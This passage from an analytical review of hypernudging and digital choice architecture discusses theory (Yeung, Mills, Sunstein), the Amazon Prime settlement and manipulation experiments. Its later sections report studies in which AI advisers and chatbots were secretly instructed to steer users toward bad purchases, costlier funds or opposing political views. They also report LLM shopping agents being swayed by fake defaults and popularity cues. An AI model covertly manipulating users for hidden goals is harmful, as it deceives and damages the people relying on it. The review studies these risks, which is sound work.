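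Opponents of regulation argue that motivated consumers can protect themselves. *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, by Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues, examines this objection for privacy settings. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, many people refused even when faced with the aggressive design. But in Gabaix and Laibson's model, customers who protect themselves don't help the others, and may even get a better deal at their expense.

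### Amazon Prime

In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over Prime, its subscription for free delivery and other benefits. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, had accused it of enrolling millions of people without their clear consent and making it hard for them to leave. Cancelling had once taken at least six clicks across four pages that offered fifteen options. Amazon staff called the process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. Amazon admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and refund $1.5 billion to an estimated 35 million customers. It also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel.

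Calo had doubted that the FTC's general powers against unfair and deceptive practices could reach digital market manipulation. In the Amazon case, the agency relied largely on a narrower 2010 law that requires online sellers to state the terms of a subscription clearly, get the customer's consent and offer a simple way to cancel. The FTC had to show only that Amazon had broken these rules, not that it had exploited a cognitive bias.

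The case also exposes a weakness in Calo's paid option. A subscription weakens a firm's incentive to sell its users' attention, but it also gives the firm more reason to keep them from leaving. Prime's customers were already paying, so Amazon had a reason to make leaving difficult. At $14.99 a month, a customer who gave up on cancelling and stayed for three more months paid about $45, while the refunds come to about $43 per eligible customer.

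## Choice architecture that learns from each user

Amazon's old cancellation process showed the same four pages to everyone who tried to leave Prime. A firm can instead let software choose a page for each customer and revise that choice after every click. Yeung (2016) argued in *'Hypernudge'* that this makes the nudge far more powerful, and that asking people for their consent, the usual legal protection, cannot control it.

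### Regulation as a control loop

Yeung studies regulation, which scholars in her field often describe as a control loop with three parts. A regulator gathers information, sets a standard, and changes behaviour that does not meet it. On roads, for example, cameras measure each car's speed, the law sets the limit, and fines make drivers slow down.

Designers can sometimes build a standard of behavior into an object. Some cars will not start until the driver fastens the seatbelt. A speed hump discourages speeding because anyone who drives over it too fast gets a jolt. But the hump collects no information about the vehicles crossing it, so it slows an ambulance on its way to an emergency along with everyone else.

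Yeung contrasts the speed hump with Google Maps navigation. The app suggests a route, which the driver is free to ignore. If she misses a turn, the app works out a new route from her current position and live traffic data. All three parts of the loop now run automatically, since the app tracks where she is, revises the best route, and gives her a new instruction.

Yeung distinguishes this kind of guidance from software that makes the decision itself, such as a lender's program that refuses a loan. With guidance the person still chooses, which is why Yeung classes it as a nudge. She describes three directions in which data keep revising the choice environment:

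- The software adjusts what a person sees as her behaviour and surroundings change. A driver who misses a turn gets a new route.
- Data flow back to the choice architect, who can store them and use them for something else, such as advertising.
- The software also responds to trends across the whole population. If thousands of phones slow down on a bridge, the app sends other drivers another way.

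A speed hump affects one or two vehicles at a time, whereas a change to Facebook's News Feed can affect millions of people at once. When Yeung was writing, the average Facebook user had access to about 1,500 posts a day and looked at 300 of them. Facebook typically changed its ranking algorithm two or three times a week.

### A worked example

Suppose a travel site uses software to sell insurance. Its loop has five steps:

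1. Observe the visitor, including her device, her past purchases and the time of day.
2. Predict how likely she is to buy under each available page design.
3. Show her the design with the best prediction, or occasionally another one to test it.
4. Record whether she buys.
5. Update the predictions and repeat with the next visit.

In symbols, the software looks for the design *d* that maximises p(buy | *x*, *d*), the probability of a sale given the visitor's data *x* and the design *d*. The economist Stuart Mills uses a similar formula for hypernudges in general in *Finding the 'nudge' in hypernudge* (2022).

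Now suppose the visitors fall into three equal groups, and 10 percent of each group buys insurance from a plain page. The site has three other designs. Each raises the share who buy by 8 percentage points in one group, has no effect in another, and deters 2 percent of visitors in the remaining group. The figures are invented.

| Share who buy | Design A | Design B | Design C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 18% | 10% | 8% |
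| Group 2 | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Group 3 | 10% | 8% | 18% |
| All visitors | 12% | 12% | 12% |

If the site has to show everyone the same page, at most 12 percent of visitors buy. If it shows each group the design that suits it, 18 percent buy. Matching raises the gain over the plain page from 2 percentage points to 8 with the same designs.

An ordinary trial of design A would show an average gain of 2 points, close to the 1.4 points that government nudges achieved. So the average effect can be small even when the effect on some people is much larger. It can also be small because the nudge does very little for anyone, in which case matching would not help.

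The benefit also depends on how well the software can tell the groups apart. Suppose it identifies a visitor's group correctly with probability *q*, and otherwise picks one of the two wrong designs at random. The share who buy, in percent, is then

10 + 8*q* − 2 × (1 − *q*)/2 = 9 + 9*q*.

Guessing at random (*q* = 1/3) gives 12 percent, no better than a single design. Guessing correctly two times in three gives 15 percent.

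The software must also learn which design suits which group. A trial needs about 290 visitors per design to have the conventional 80 percent chance of distinguishing a rate of 18 percent from one of 10 percent, and about 3,200 to distinguish 10 percent from 8. A large travel site can find that many visitors quickly, but no single customer visits thousands of times. The software therefore has to pool data from people who resemble one another, so most of what it learns about each user comes from the behavior of similar users.

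Beermann (2025), in *The Three Waves of Digital Nudging*, distinguishes static, personalised and dynamic nudges. In Beermann's example, showing everyone design A is a static nudge, and matching designs to groups once is a personalised one. A dynamic system keeps checking those matches. If group 1 grows tired of design A and its sales fall to 9 percent, the software can move that group to design B, which still sells to 10 percent.

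*Designing Adaptive Digital Nudging Systems with LLM-Driven Reasoning* (2026) proposes a system, built around a large language model, that would remove the fixed menu of designs. Its components track the user's context, generate nudges, choose a strategy and track the outcomes. Others check for ethical problems and unfairness and explain the system to users. The system also estimates whether a user is thinking quickly or carefully. This may be its least reliable part, given the limits of that distinction, and a system with good records of what people did could probably work without the estimate.

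### Why Yeung thinks consent fails

Data protection law relies heavily on notice and consent, in which a firm explains what it will do with people's data and they agree. Yeung collects several reasons to doubt that this agreement means much. Most people do not read privacy policies, and one study estimated that reading them all would take 244 hours a year, or about six working weeks. People also deal with hundreds of services, and the harm may come from the combination, so they cannot judge it one service at a time.

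People are often unsure how much they care about privacy, and rely on defaults and page design to decide. A firm can therefore use both to get them to agree to further nudging.

Better notices would not solve the problem. Helen Nissenbaum, one of the philosophers behind the hidden-influence account, describes a "transparency paradox" in which a notice detailed enough to inform people is too long for them to absorb, while a short one leaves out what they need to know. Firms are also supposed to state their purpose when they collect data, but much of the value of large data sets comes from uses that nobody had planned. Facebook had probably not thought of its experiment on users' emotions when those users signed up, so it could hardly have told them about it then.

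Yeung thinks that even valid consent to data collection would not be enough, because people have a separate right not to be deceived. She imagines a cafeteria where a sign at the entrance explains that the staff display healthy food more prominently so that customers will choose it. The sign may remove the objection to the nudge, especially if customers can eat elsewhere.

She then imagines two notices on Facebook. One says that an algorithm selects posts to promote the company's commercial success. The first notice would not excuse Facebook for secretly using the News Feed to influence an election, because users could not guess that from reading it. The other says that the algorithm encourages people to favour the candidates Facebook prefers. Users who read this notice and stayed might have agreed to the deception in advance, but most users would never read it.

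Like Bovens, Yeung expects disclosure to weaken a nudge, but Mills points to several experiments in which nudges still worked after researchers disclosed them. He knew of no such test for hypernudges, so they might also keep most of their influence when honestly disclosed. If so, well-meaning designers could tell users about a hypernudge without losing much of its effect, but disclosure would do little to protect users from designers with worse intentions.

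### What liberal theory leaves out

Yeung thinks that if every user read the notice, understood it and agreed, liberal political theory would provide no grounds for objecting, even if Facebook designed its features to keep people logged in so that they saw more advertisements. She considers this a defect in the theory.

Drawing on the legal scholar Julie Cohen, she argues that liberals treat a person's ability to choose as independent of their surroundings, and so ask only whether someone interfered with the choice. But people form their tastes and how they understand themselves partly through the technology they use. A feed that selects what someone reads for ten years may influence what they want, and their consent at the beginning cannot settle whether that influence was good for them.

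Yeung compares users to gamblers in American casinos, where the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll found an "asymmetric collusion". Gamblers go willingly, and the industry uses data on their play to design machines that keep them there. Yeung fears that people who accept convenient personalised services may similarly lose some of their capacity to develop as individuals and take part in democracy.

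The legal scholar John Danaher accepts much of Yeung's argument but doubts that liberalism is so limited. In *Algocracy as Hypernudging* (2017), he calls mainstream liberal theory "pretty capacious". He has a point, because many liberals care about how people form their preferences as well as whether they consented. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, for instance, hold that autonomous people must be able to endorse their reasons as their own. Yeung herself mentions theories of "relational autonomy", which take account of people's dependence on others. Her criticism works best against the narrower view that only consent matters, and much privacy law comes close to that view.

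Her comparison with gambling needs more evidence than she gives. Some people may use social media compulsively, but this does not show that people who follow a map to an appointment are losing the capacity to govern themselves.

*Beyond possessive agency* (Mbioh, 2025) argues that British and European technology laws wrongly treat agency as something an individual possesses. It uses TikTok and YouTube to show how recommendation systems complicate that view.

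### Privacy in making decisions

The philosopher Marjolein Lanzing, whose account of hypernudging Mills discusses, bases a more specific objection on privacy. Privacy usually means a person's control over who has information about them. Lanzing adds decisional privacy, which protects people from unwanted interference in their decisions. Whether interference is unwanted depends on the relationship. A woman may welcome her husband's opinion on how she raises their children but resent the same opinion from her boss.

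Lanzing applies this to fitness trackers, whose users have asked for advice. Suppose a tracker's app detects that a user is drinking more alcohol and recommends self-help books, a nearby doctor and several insurance policies. The user can still live as she likes, so she has not lost her autonomy. But a company with something to sell is now involved in a decision about her health, which she did not expect. Her response then gives the company more data, which it can use to influence her next decision. Losing control over her information and losing control over who interferes in her decisions therefore reinforce each other.

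An advantage of this account is that critics don't have to prove that the recommendations worked. Its weakness is that it relies on what people reasonably expect. If every tracker sold insurance, users would come to expect it, and it would be harder to explain why the company was intruding. Lanzing would need a standard for reasonable expectations that does not simply follow what firms have made normal.

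### Mills on nudges that follow people

Mills concludes that personalisation alone does not make a nudge a hypernudge. For example, American school districts have texted students about applying for financial aid, using a short computer script to tell each student to start or finish the form, depending on their progress. These nudges are personal, but they change only from time to time and use very little data. Mills defines hypernudges as "systems of nudges which change over time and in response to feedback". The individual nudges may be quite ordinary, because the way the system connects them distinguishes a hypernudge.

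This definition highlights persistence. A driver who takes a speed hump at full speed does not face a new one in response, and someone who declines to become an organ donor is not pursued with a smaller request. But a driver who ignores Google Maps gets another instruction at once, and a user who skips a recommended video is shown another. Lanzing notes that often the only way to opt out is to leave the service. That is easy with a map, but difficult with a social network that all one's friends use.

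Repetition can make a weak influence much stronger. If a customer has a 90 percent chance of refusing each offer, and her refusals are independent, her chance of refusing ten in a row is about 35 percent (0.9¹⁰). Real refusals are not independent, since someone who has refused nine times will probably refuse again. Still, refusing ten offers takes more effort than refusing one. A system of nudges could therefore fail Thaler and Sunstein's requirement that a nudge be easy and cheap to avoid, even if each nudge meets it.

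Mills calls this the burden of avoidance, and adds a burden of understanding. Some researchers have suggested letting users decide how a news feed ranks posts. For example, a user could give 50 percent of the weight to the number of likes, 25 percent to how recent a post is, and 25 percent to its similarity to posts she has enjoyed. Even with these seemingly simple settings, she would not know how the company measures similarity. In 2013 a Facebook manager said the News Feed used as many as 100,000 variables. A magazine's analysis found that five of them explained most of the ranking, though Mills doubts that its statistics would withstand scrutiny.

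The last burden Mills describes is experimentation, since a system that learns from its users has to try things on them. TikTok occasionally shows people videos they may not like to learn more about them, and Google Maps has reportedly sent drivers on slower routes to collect data about poorly mapped roads. On the invented travel site, a third of the visitors in a randomised test would see the design that suits them worst. Those visitors might only skip the insurance, but a driver sent on a slower route loses time for the benefit of other drivers, usually without knowing it. Mills also mentions that a system may change its users' preferences to make them more predictable, a concern that alignment researchers have developed further.

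### Whether maps and search engines exploit biases

Yeung says that hypernudges deliberately exploit cognitive weaknesses, mainly through "priming". In her account, a search engine primes users by placing some links above others, and few people look beyond the first page or two. But priming usually means that exposure to one thing changes how people respond to another, often without their noticing. Users who click on the top link may expect the search engine to put useful pages first. They cannot read hundreds of thousands of pages, so relying on the ranking is a sensible way to save time.

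A driver has even better reasons to follow a navigation app, because it has live traffic data that she lacks. The speed hump is also a poor example of exploiting bias. It works because jolts are unpleasant and may damage the car, and Mills doubts that it is a nudge at all.

Much of Yeung's concern holds despite this objection. If an app secretly sent drivers on a longer route so that they passed a restaurant that had paid for customers, it would wrong them by abusing their trust, and drivers who reasoned perfectly would be just as easy to mislead. Yeung observes that leaving out relevant information can be deceptive and almost impossible for users to detect. Deception is a stronger basis for her critique than priming because it does not depend on users being irrational.

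It is also unclear whether these systems always leave people free to choose. Jesse and Jannach (2020), in *Digital Nudging with Recommender Systems*, classify the ranking of recommendations as a positioning nudge, like the order of dishes on a counter. They say that showing only some of the options can count as a hiding nudge, but that removing options altogether for certain users would violate the freedom of choice that some definitions of digital nudging require. An online shop with a million products has to leave nearly all of them off the first screen, so its customers' freedom to choose depends on whether they can easily find the others, for example with a good search box.

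Jesse and Jannach found 87 nudging mechanisms in the literature, but researchers had studied only a small share of them in recommender systems. Some mechanisms use a bias, while others provide a useful reminder or clearer information. Either kind could produce the 8 extra points on the travel site. The software would record the same gain whether Design A told people with heart conditions that the policy covers them or showed anxious people a false countdown clock.

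### Sunstein's choice engines

In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2024) thinks personalisation could make nudges better for people, because a nudge with a good average effect can still do harm if it influences the wrong people. Calorie labels are largely meant for people who struggle with self-control, but they seem to have more effect on people who have it. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks show a similar pattern, and the average person in a large sample would have paid about a dollar not to see them. Some households would pay to stop receiving reports on their energy use. Sending the reports only to people who want them could keep most of the benefit and avoid much of the annoyance.

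He proposes "choice engines", which ask people about themselves and their preferences and then recommend what to choose. Someone might ask for a laptop that costs less than $1,200, weighs under three pounds and runs for eight hours. A choice engine could also correct for present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs. It might show that a car costing $800 more would save $8,000 in fuel over ten years.

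Employers could use the same approach to give each worker a different pension default, since a plan that suits a 30-year-old may not suit a 60-year-old. This would help with the weakness in Hausman's rules of thumb, because an employer who knew that a worker had expensive debts could give her a lower contribution rate. But it would not help much with Ana, since more data about her choices cannot reveal a preference she does not have.

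Sunstein allows for different degrees of pressure. A choice engine could simply list suitable plans, or it could make people click through several warnings before they choose one with high fees. He calls such obstacles "light patterns" when they help consumers. They are the same devices as dark patterns, so the difference depends on whether the designer is right about what helps. Sunstein acknowledges that a self-interested firm could use a choice engine to put people in expensive plans, and that AI may have biases of its own. He wants legal safeguards against deception and manipulation.

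Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, bases the case for choice engines on autonomy and dignity, and invokes John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, who defended freedom of choice partly by appealing to what individuals know. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that this defence becomes awkward if the machine knows better than the chooser. It also objects that even a liberal choice engine steers people towards choices they would not have made on their own.

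That objection is too broad, because a good librarian also leads people to books they would not have found. It is stronger against engines that set defaults than against those that answer questions. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) goes further, proposing AI that helps people think by asking them questions instead of arranging their options. This resembles boosting, which also takes time.

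Governments may also find it harder than shops to make these systems work. *AI-enhanced nudging in public policy* (2025) argues that they cannot simply copy the private sector's success, and that AI nudges in public policy are likely to be less effective and carry more serious risks. One likely reason is that the loop needs a result that can be measured quickly. A travel site can record within minutes whether a visitor bought insurance, but an employer may wait forty years to find out whether Ana saved enough. Until then, its software would have to learn from something easier to count, such as how few employees opt out, and inertia distorts that figure.

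## What experiments show about machines exploiting individual weaknesses

Critics of hypernudging tend to claim that software can exploit people's biases, that it does this better when it knows the individual, and that it does this better when nobody notices. Each claim needs a different test. On the travel site, a test of the first would compare insurance sales from a page with a pre-ticked box and a plain page. A test of the second would compare a design that suits the visitor's group with one that suits a different group. A test of the third would compare two pages that are identical except that one has a notice explaining what the software is doing. Most experiments make only one of these comparisons, but people often cite them as evidence for all three claims.

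### Fewer happy posts on Facebook

The most notorious experiment tested none of the three claims cleanly. For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of about 689,000 users without telling them. It showed some users fewer of their friends' posts containing positive words, and others fewer containing negative words. For control groups, it left out posts at random. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock counted the emotional words in the users' own posts and published the results in 2014.

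Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand. The largest effect in the study was 0.02 standard deviations, which only an enormous sample could detect. Word counts are also a poor measure of mood, since someone may hold back a cheerful post when friends sound gloomy. *Digital emotional regulation paradox* cites the experiment as evidence of the "powerful influence" of curated content on users' emotions, but the effect was too small to support that claim.

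Facebook also experimented on people who had not knowingly agreed. *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media* (Ferrara and Yang, 2015) avoided this problem by observing Twitter users for a week without changing their feeds. But without random assignment, it is harder to tell whether people pick up a mood from their friends or are in the same mood for other reasons.

### An adversary that practised on a model of people

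Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, came much closer to the critics' fear. They wanted a program that could learn by trial and error to steer people's choices. Such a program needs far more practice than human volunteers can provide, so they built a substitute for it to practise on. The method has four steps:

1. Collect records of people playing a simple game under ordinary conditions.
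2. Train a neural network on these records to predict a player's next choice from everything that has happened so far in the game.
3. Train a second program, the adversary, to play against the network. The adversary scores whenever the network does what the adversary's designers want.
4. Set the adversary on new human players.

In the first game, a player chooses between a left and a right square 100 times. After each choice, a smiling or sad face shows whether it earned a one-cent reward. The adversary decides beforehand which squares carry a reward. Its goal is to make the player favour one square, say the left, but it must place exactly 25 rewards on each square.

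The network learned from the records of 484 people, and the adversary was then tested on 157 new participants. The new participants chose the target square 70 percent of the time, although both squares carried the same number of rewards.

The adversary managed this by controlling which rewards people saw. Simulations suggest that it began by rewarding the left square repeatedly. Once a player had settled there, it placed the right square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to choose right, which used up that square's quota unnoticed. It also rewarded the left square less often, to save rewards for later, but increased them again if the player strayed. Some simulated players tried the right square, got nothing and went straight back to the left. The adversary learned to put a reward on the right just after they had left it.

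These players were probably not making a mistake. They favoured the side that had rewarded them, and a perfect reasoner who saw the same faces might have done the same. Still, the adversary relied on something particular to human choice. When Dezfouli and colleagues tested it against a standard learning algorithm, it steered only 55 percent of choices to the target. An adversary trained on that algorithm steered only 58 percent when tested against the model of people.

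The second game tested attention. Players had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape, such as an orange circle, but not when they saw a rare one, such as a blue triangle. The rare shape appeared in a tenth of the 350 trials, and the adversary could control only which trials those were. The 139 players who faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary placed more of the rare shapes late in the game, when people make more mistakes, but spread them out enough that players did not become alert. It received no information about the individual player, so personalisation played no part in its success.

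In the third game, the player received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could entrust any of it to the adversary, which received triple that amount and chose how much to give back. When its goal was to earn as much as possible, the adversary repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. When its goal was to equalise earnings, the same method produced a fairer split than random repayments.

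These were simple games played for pennies, and few sellers control a customer's experience as completely as the adversary controlled the games. In the first game, the adversary responded to each player's choices, but no human played against a version that ignored them, so the experiment cannot show how much this adaptation added. The strongest result concerns the first of the three claims. A program found ways to steer people without anyone naming a bias for it to use, though its creators left it to later research to determine how its tactics relate to the known biases.

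*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) introduced the left-or-right game and launched a competition to test whether mathematical models of choice could steer people better than the qualitative principles nudge designers use. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* describes one of the entries in the competition, which had 3,521 players. The entry rewarded the target side in a regular pattern with gradually longer gaps, and suspended the pattern when a player tried the other side. This rule can be written in a few lines, so steering people in this game may not require a sophisticated model of them.

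### Advisers with a secret score

A chatbot that gives advice is a more realistic case. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, randomly assigned 233 people to one of three advisers built on the language model GPT-4o. Each person considered three hypothetical problems, which were either all purchases, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or all emotional difficulties, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each problem had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best. The bad purchases included a product that did not exist and a cheap one whose subscription fees eventually exceeded the buyer's budget. People rated the options, exchanged at least ten messages with the adviser, and rated them again.

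The neutral adviser tried to help. The second secretly earned 100 points for persuading the user to choose a particular bad option, 50 for any other bad option and none for the best one. The third had the same scoring and a list of manipulative tactics from psychology, such as guilt trips and urgency.

The study appeared in a journal in September 2026 under a new title. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that the two manipulative advisers made the odds of people preferring a bad option roughly five to eight times as high. The shift reached 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for emotional problems. The list of tactics did not reliably add to the effect. It may have made people suspicious, since 29 percent of those who discussed purchases with the third adviser volunteered that it seemed to have ulterior motives, compared with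 13 percent for the second. Most people still described both advisers as helpful.

The experiment's main weakness is that participants rated imaginary products for an imaginary buyer, with little information beyond what the adviser told them. Trusting the adviser was reasonable, so the results may reflect misplaced trust more than cognitive bias. Each of the six combinations of adviser and topic also had only about 39 people. Sabour and colleagues gave all three advisers the user's personality profile, and none of the advisers disclosed its goal, so there was no comparison group for either personalisation or concealment.

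### Advertisements matched to personality

In 2017, Sandra Matz and colleagues published the most famous test of personalisation, a set of three advertising experiments on Facebook. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* reports that the experiments reached over 3.5 million people and covered only two traits, extraversion and openness to experience. The researchers knew from earlier data which Facebook pages extraverts and introverts tended to like, so they bought advertisements aimed at people who liked those pages instead of testing each person's personality.

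In the largest experiment, a beauty retailer tested two advertisements, one designed for extraverts and one for introverts, on both groups. About 3.1 million people saw them and 390 bought something. People were about 1.5 times as likely to buy when the advertisement matched their group. Purchases rose from roughly 1 to 1.5 per 10,000 viewers, so matching the advertisement left almost everybody's behaviour unchanged.

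Even that gain is uncertain. Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that Facebook did not assign viewers to advertisements at random. Its software shows an advertisement to people who resemble those who have already responded to it. Among extraverts, for example, it might have shown the lively advertisement mostly to frequent shoppers and the quiet one mostly to others. The lively one would then sell more even if personality made no difference. A larger sample would not fix this, because the two audiences would still differ.

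Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had been selling this technique to campaigns. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) recounts how the firm's chief executive, Alexander Nix, promoted its supposed success at moving voters by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities. The firm closed in 2018 after several countries opened investigations. A British parliamentary committee condemned targeting that played on people's fears and prejudices, but its condemnation did not measure the effect of such targeting.

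Cambridge Analytica is the best-known example of psychological manipulation by data, but the case is much better evidence of a privacy violation than of influence. Investigators established that the firm had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz app. Nobody has shown that its personality profiles changed an election, and company executives conceded to the *New York Times* in 2017 that they had not used the profiles in Donald Trump's campaign. Britain's data protection regulator, which ended its inquiry in 2020, reported that the firm's methods were mostly standard, that its predictions were probably much less accurate for new people, and that some of the firm's own staff were sceptical. Contrary to many accounts, the regulator also found no significant involvement in the Brexit referendum.

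Language models have since made tailored messages easy to write. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that ChatGPT's messages were more influential when it matched them to the reader's psychological profile. The 1,788 participants were divided among seven sub-studies, with about 255 in each, which is a small sample for measuring a small advantage.

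Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation, it was more persuasive than human debaters. Without those facts, it was not reliably more persuasive. Because the main comparison was with humans, these results don't establish how much personalisation itself helped. The two versions of GPT-4 could differ little even if only the personalised one passed the threshold for statistical significance.

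Larger studies that directly compared tailored and untailored messages have found smaller effects. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts tested GPT-4's political messages on more than 8,000 people in 2024, and the tailored ones were not detectably more persuasive overall. In 2025, Hackenburg and other colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people and found that personalisation increased persuasion by less than a percentage point on average. Training the models to persuade, or telling them to pack in information, had a much larger effect.

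Matching designs to users worked on the fictional travel site because the software could distinguish groups that responded to different designs. A personality score or a voter's age may not identify such groups. The experiments also mostly relied on a guess about what would suit a type of person. None measured how much more effective a hypernudge would be if it revised that guess after each response.

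### Whether secrecy makes influence stronger

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, ran one of the few experiments that varied disclosure. About 3,700 people built savings plans and chose between two funds that tracked the same index. One charged a small commission on each contribution and 9 percent of the final balance. The other charged three times the commission but 3 percent of the final balance. Which fund was better depended on how much a person contributed, not on how the index performed.

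Some people could ask a chatbot, which had secret instructions to promote one of the funds subtly. Others used a chatbot that introduced itself as their own bank's assistant, after learning that another participant, playing the bank, would earn money depending on their choice. A third group consulted a human adviser whom they knew to be on commission. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) reports the results:

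| Advice | Share who chose the better fund |
|---|---|
| None | 64% |
| Chatbot promoting the better fund | 87% |
| Chatbot promoting the worse fund | 34% |
| Bank's chatbot promoting the worse fund, interest disclosed | 35% |
| Human on commission promoting the worse fund | 49% |

Disclosing the bank's interest gave people no measurable protection, but this result should be read with caution. A bank's name may make people more trusting, which could cancel out the suspicion the disclosure raised. People were also told about the bank's money, but not that the chatbot had instructions to steer them. The choice itself was hard, since a third of people got it wrong on their own. Advice would probably matter less where the answer was obvious. Personalisation can explain little of the effect, because most people sent the chatbot only one message.

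Other experiments have tested explicit warnings. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, compared political advertisements that did or did not match the reader's personality, each with and without a pop-up warning. The matched advertisements kept their advantage despite the warning, which suggests that targeting does not depend on secrecy. However, responses to an advertisement in a study may not translate into votes. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes a similar result among more than 2,500 people who wrote about issues such as the death penalty with a biased autocomplete tool. Their opinions shifted towards the tool's bias, even when they were warned beforehand.

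These results weaken the claim that concealment gives influence its power, though they leave the hidden-influence account's moral objection to secrecy untouched.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) seems at first to show that secrecy weakens persuasion. In the study, 3,160 American voters spent four weeks getting used to a general-purpose chatbot the researchers had built. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot secretly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of those groups finished with a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

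The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation by 0.36. Converted to votes on a proposed payment of $1,500 a month, these effects would be about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

But the two groups did not receive the same arguments. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the topic, even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested questions to the platform. The chatbot raised it in only 3.4 percent of conversations, with a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Adjusting for the people who never encountered the topic only doubles the covert effect, to about 0.07. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect immediately, before it could fade. In a separate test on the same platform, an effect on attitudes to social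 media shrank by 40 percent in three weeks. If the open conversation's effect faded at that rate, it would still be about 0.22, more than six times the unadjusted covert effect.

So the experiment identifies a drawback of concealment, though it does not isolate the effect of concealment. To avoid suspicion, a chatbot has to wait for an opening and then keep its argument short. Even this restrained version seemed slightly more biased to users, who were less willing to recommend it. This is fairly reassuring about political persuasion, since most people rarely discuss politics with a chatbot. It is less reassuring about shopping, because the customer raises the subject. The savings experiment, for example, did not require waiting for an opening to discuss funds.

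### Nudging the machine that chooses

An AI agent booking a trip for a traveller has to read the same page, with its ticked insurance box, and may be easier to steer than the traveller. Manuel Cherep and colleagues tested language models on a game originally made for people, in which the player looks for the most valuable of several baskets of hidden prizes. Revealing each prize uses up points, according to PsyPost's *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans*, so a good player weighs the points lost by looking against the chance of finding a better basket. The researchers set one basket as the default, suggested one, or highlighted some of the information.

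Accepting a default can be sensible in this game because it saves the player the effort of looking. It becomes a mistake when the default is unrelated to what the player wants, and the models followed such misleading nudges far more than people did. The game is simple and the models received it as text, whereas a shopping agent has to navigate a real page.

In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) ran 3,600 agents, built on six models from three companies, in a simulated online grocery store. Each agent picked one product from each of six categories. Some saw a preselected product, and others saw a message about what other shoppers chose. Half reasoned at length before choosing, and the other half did not reason at all.

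Both nudges, the default option and information about other shoppers' choices, worked. More reasoning made agents less likely to keep the default but more likely to follow other shoppers. The first effect occurred mainly in the companies' flagship models, and the second mainly in their smaller ones. An agent that deliberates may treat popularity as evidence of quality, as a person would, and a dishonest shop can fake popularity. The 3,600 agents were copies of only six models, so the experiment cannot show how other models would behave.

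Frey and Ethayarajh's study of listings on Etsy, a real marketplace, measures how much information a listing's text gives about whether an agent would select it, and how that amount changed after ChatGPT's release. The amount is measured in bits, a unit of information. If an agent would select half of all listings, someone who has not read a listing faces one bit of uncertainty about whether the agent would select it. If the text allows a prediction that is right 90 percent of the time, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the text has supplied 0.53 bits. Across the Etsy listings, the information supplied by the text rose by more than 40 percent of the largest possible increase.

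The rise did not appear in a comparison set of regulated text, and the spread of AI-written listings could not explain it. A listing that clearly states the size and material also helps an agent choose well, so the rise is not evidence that the agents chose badly. But when Frey and Ethayarajh tested human readers, they found little or no change in how informative the listings were to them. A shopper who checked the page after the agent had bought something would probably not notice what had influenced the agent's choice.

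## How the bias-exploitation model entered AI ethics and law

By 2019 several European institutions had warned of algorithmic manipulation, although researchers had not yet run most of these experiments. The case for new rules then depended mainly on theory and on the 2018 Cambridge Analytica scandal. Lawmakers have since turned the idea into binding prohibitions, but their legal tests draw more on older consumer law than on the psychology of nudging.

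### A cafeteria rearranged for every visitor

In the 2010s, most work in AI ethics concerned decisions that software makes about people, such as whether to offer them a loan. In *Invisible Influence*, presented at the AI, Ethics, and Society conference, Susser (2019) urged his colleagues to look at software that influences people's own decisions. He imagined a version of Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria in which the food is arranged differently for each customer. This would be difficult in a real cafeteria, but websites and apps routinely tailor how they present options to each user. Susser calls the result "adaptive choice architectures".

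Most of the argument comes from earlier authors. Susser took from Thaler, Sunstein and Kahneman the claim that people make most decisions quickly, and from Yeung the claim that personalised nudges are much more powerful than ordinary ones. He cited Calo and the legal scholar Tal Zarsky on tailored marketing. He left out some of the original caution, describing heuristics as "fairly unreliable", whereas Tversky and Kahneman had thought them usually effective. He also gives no estimate of how much more a rearranged cafeteria would influence people.

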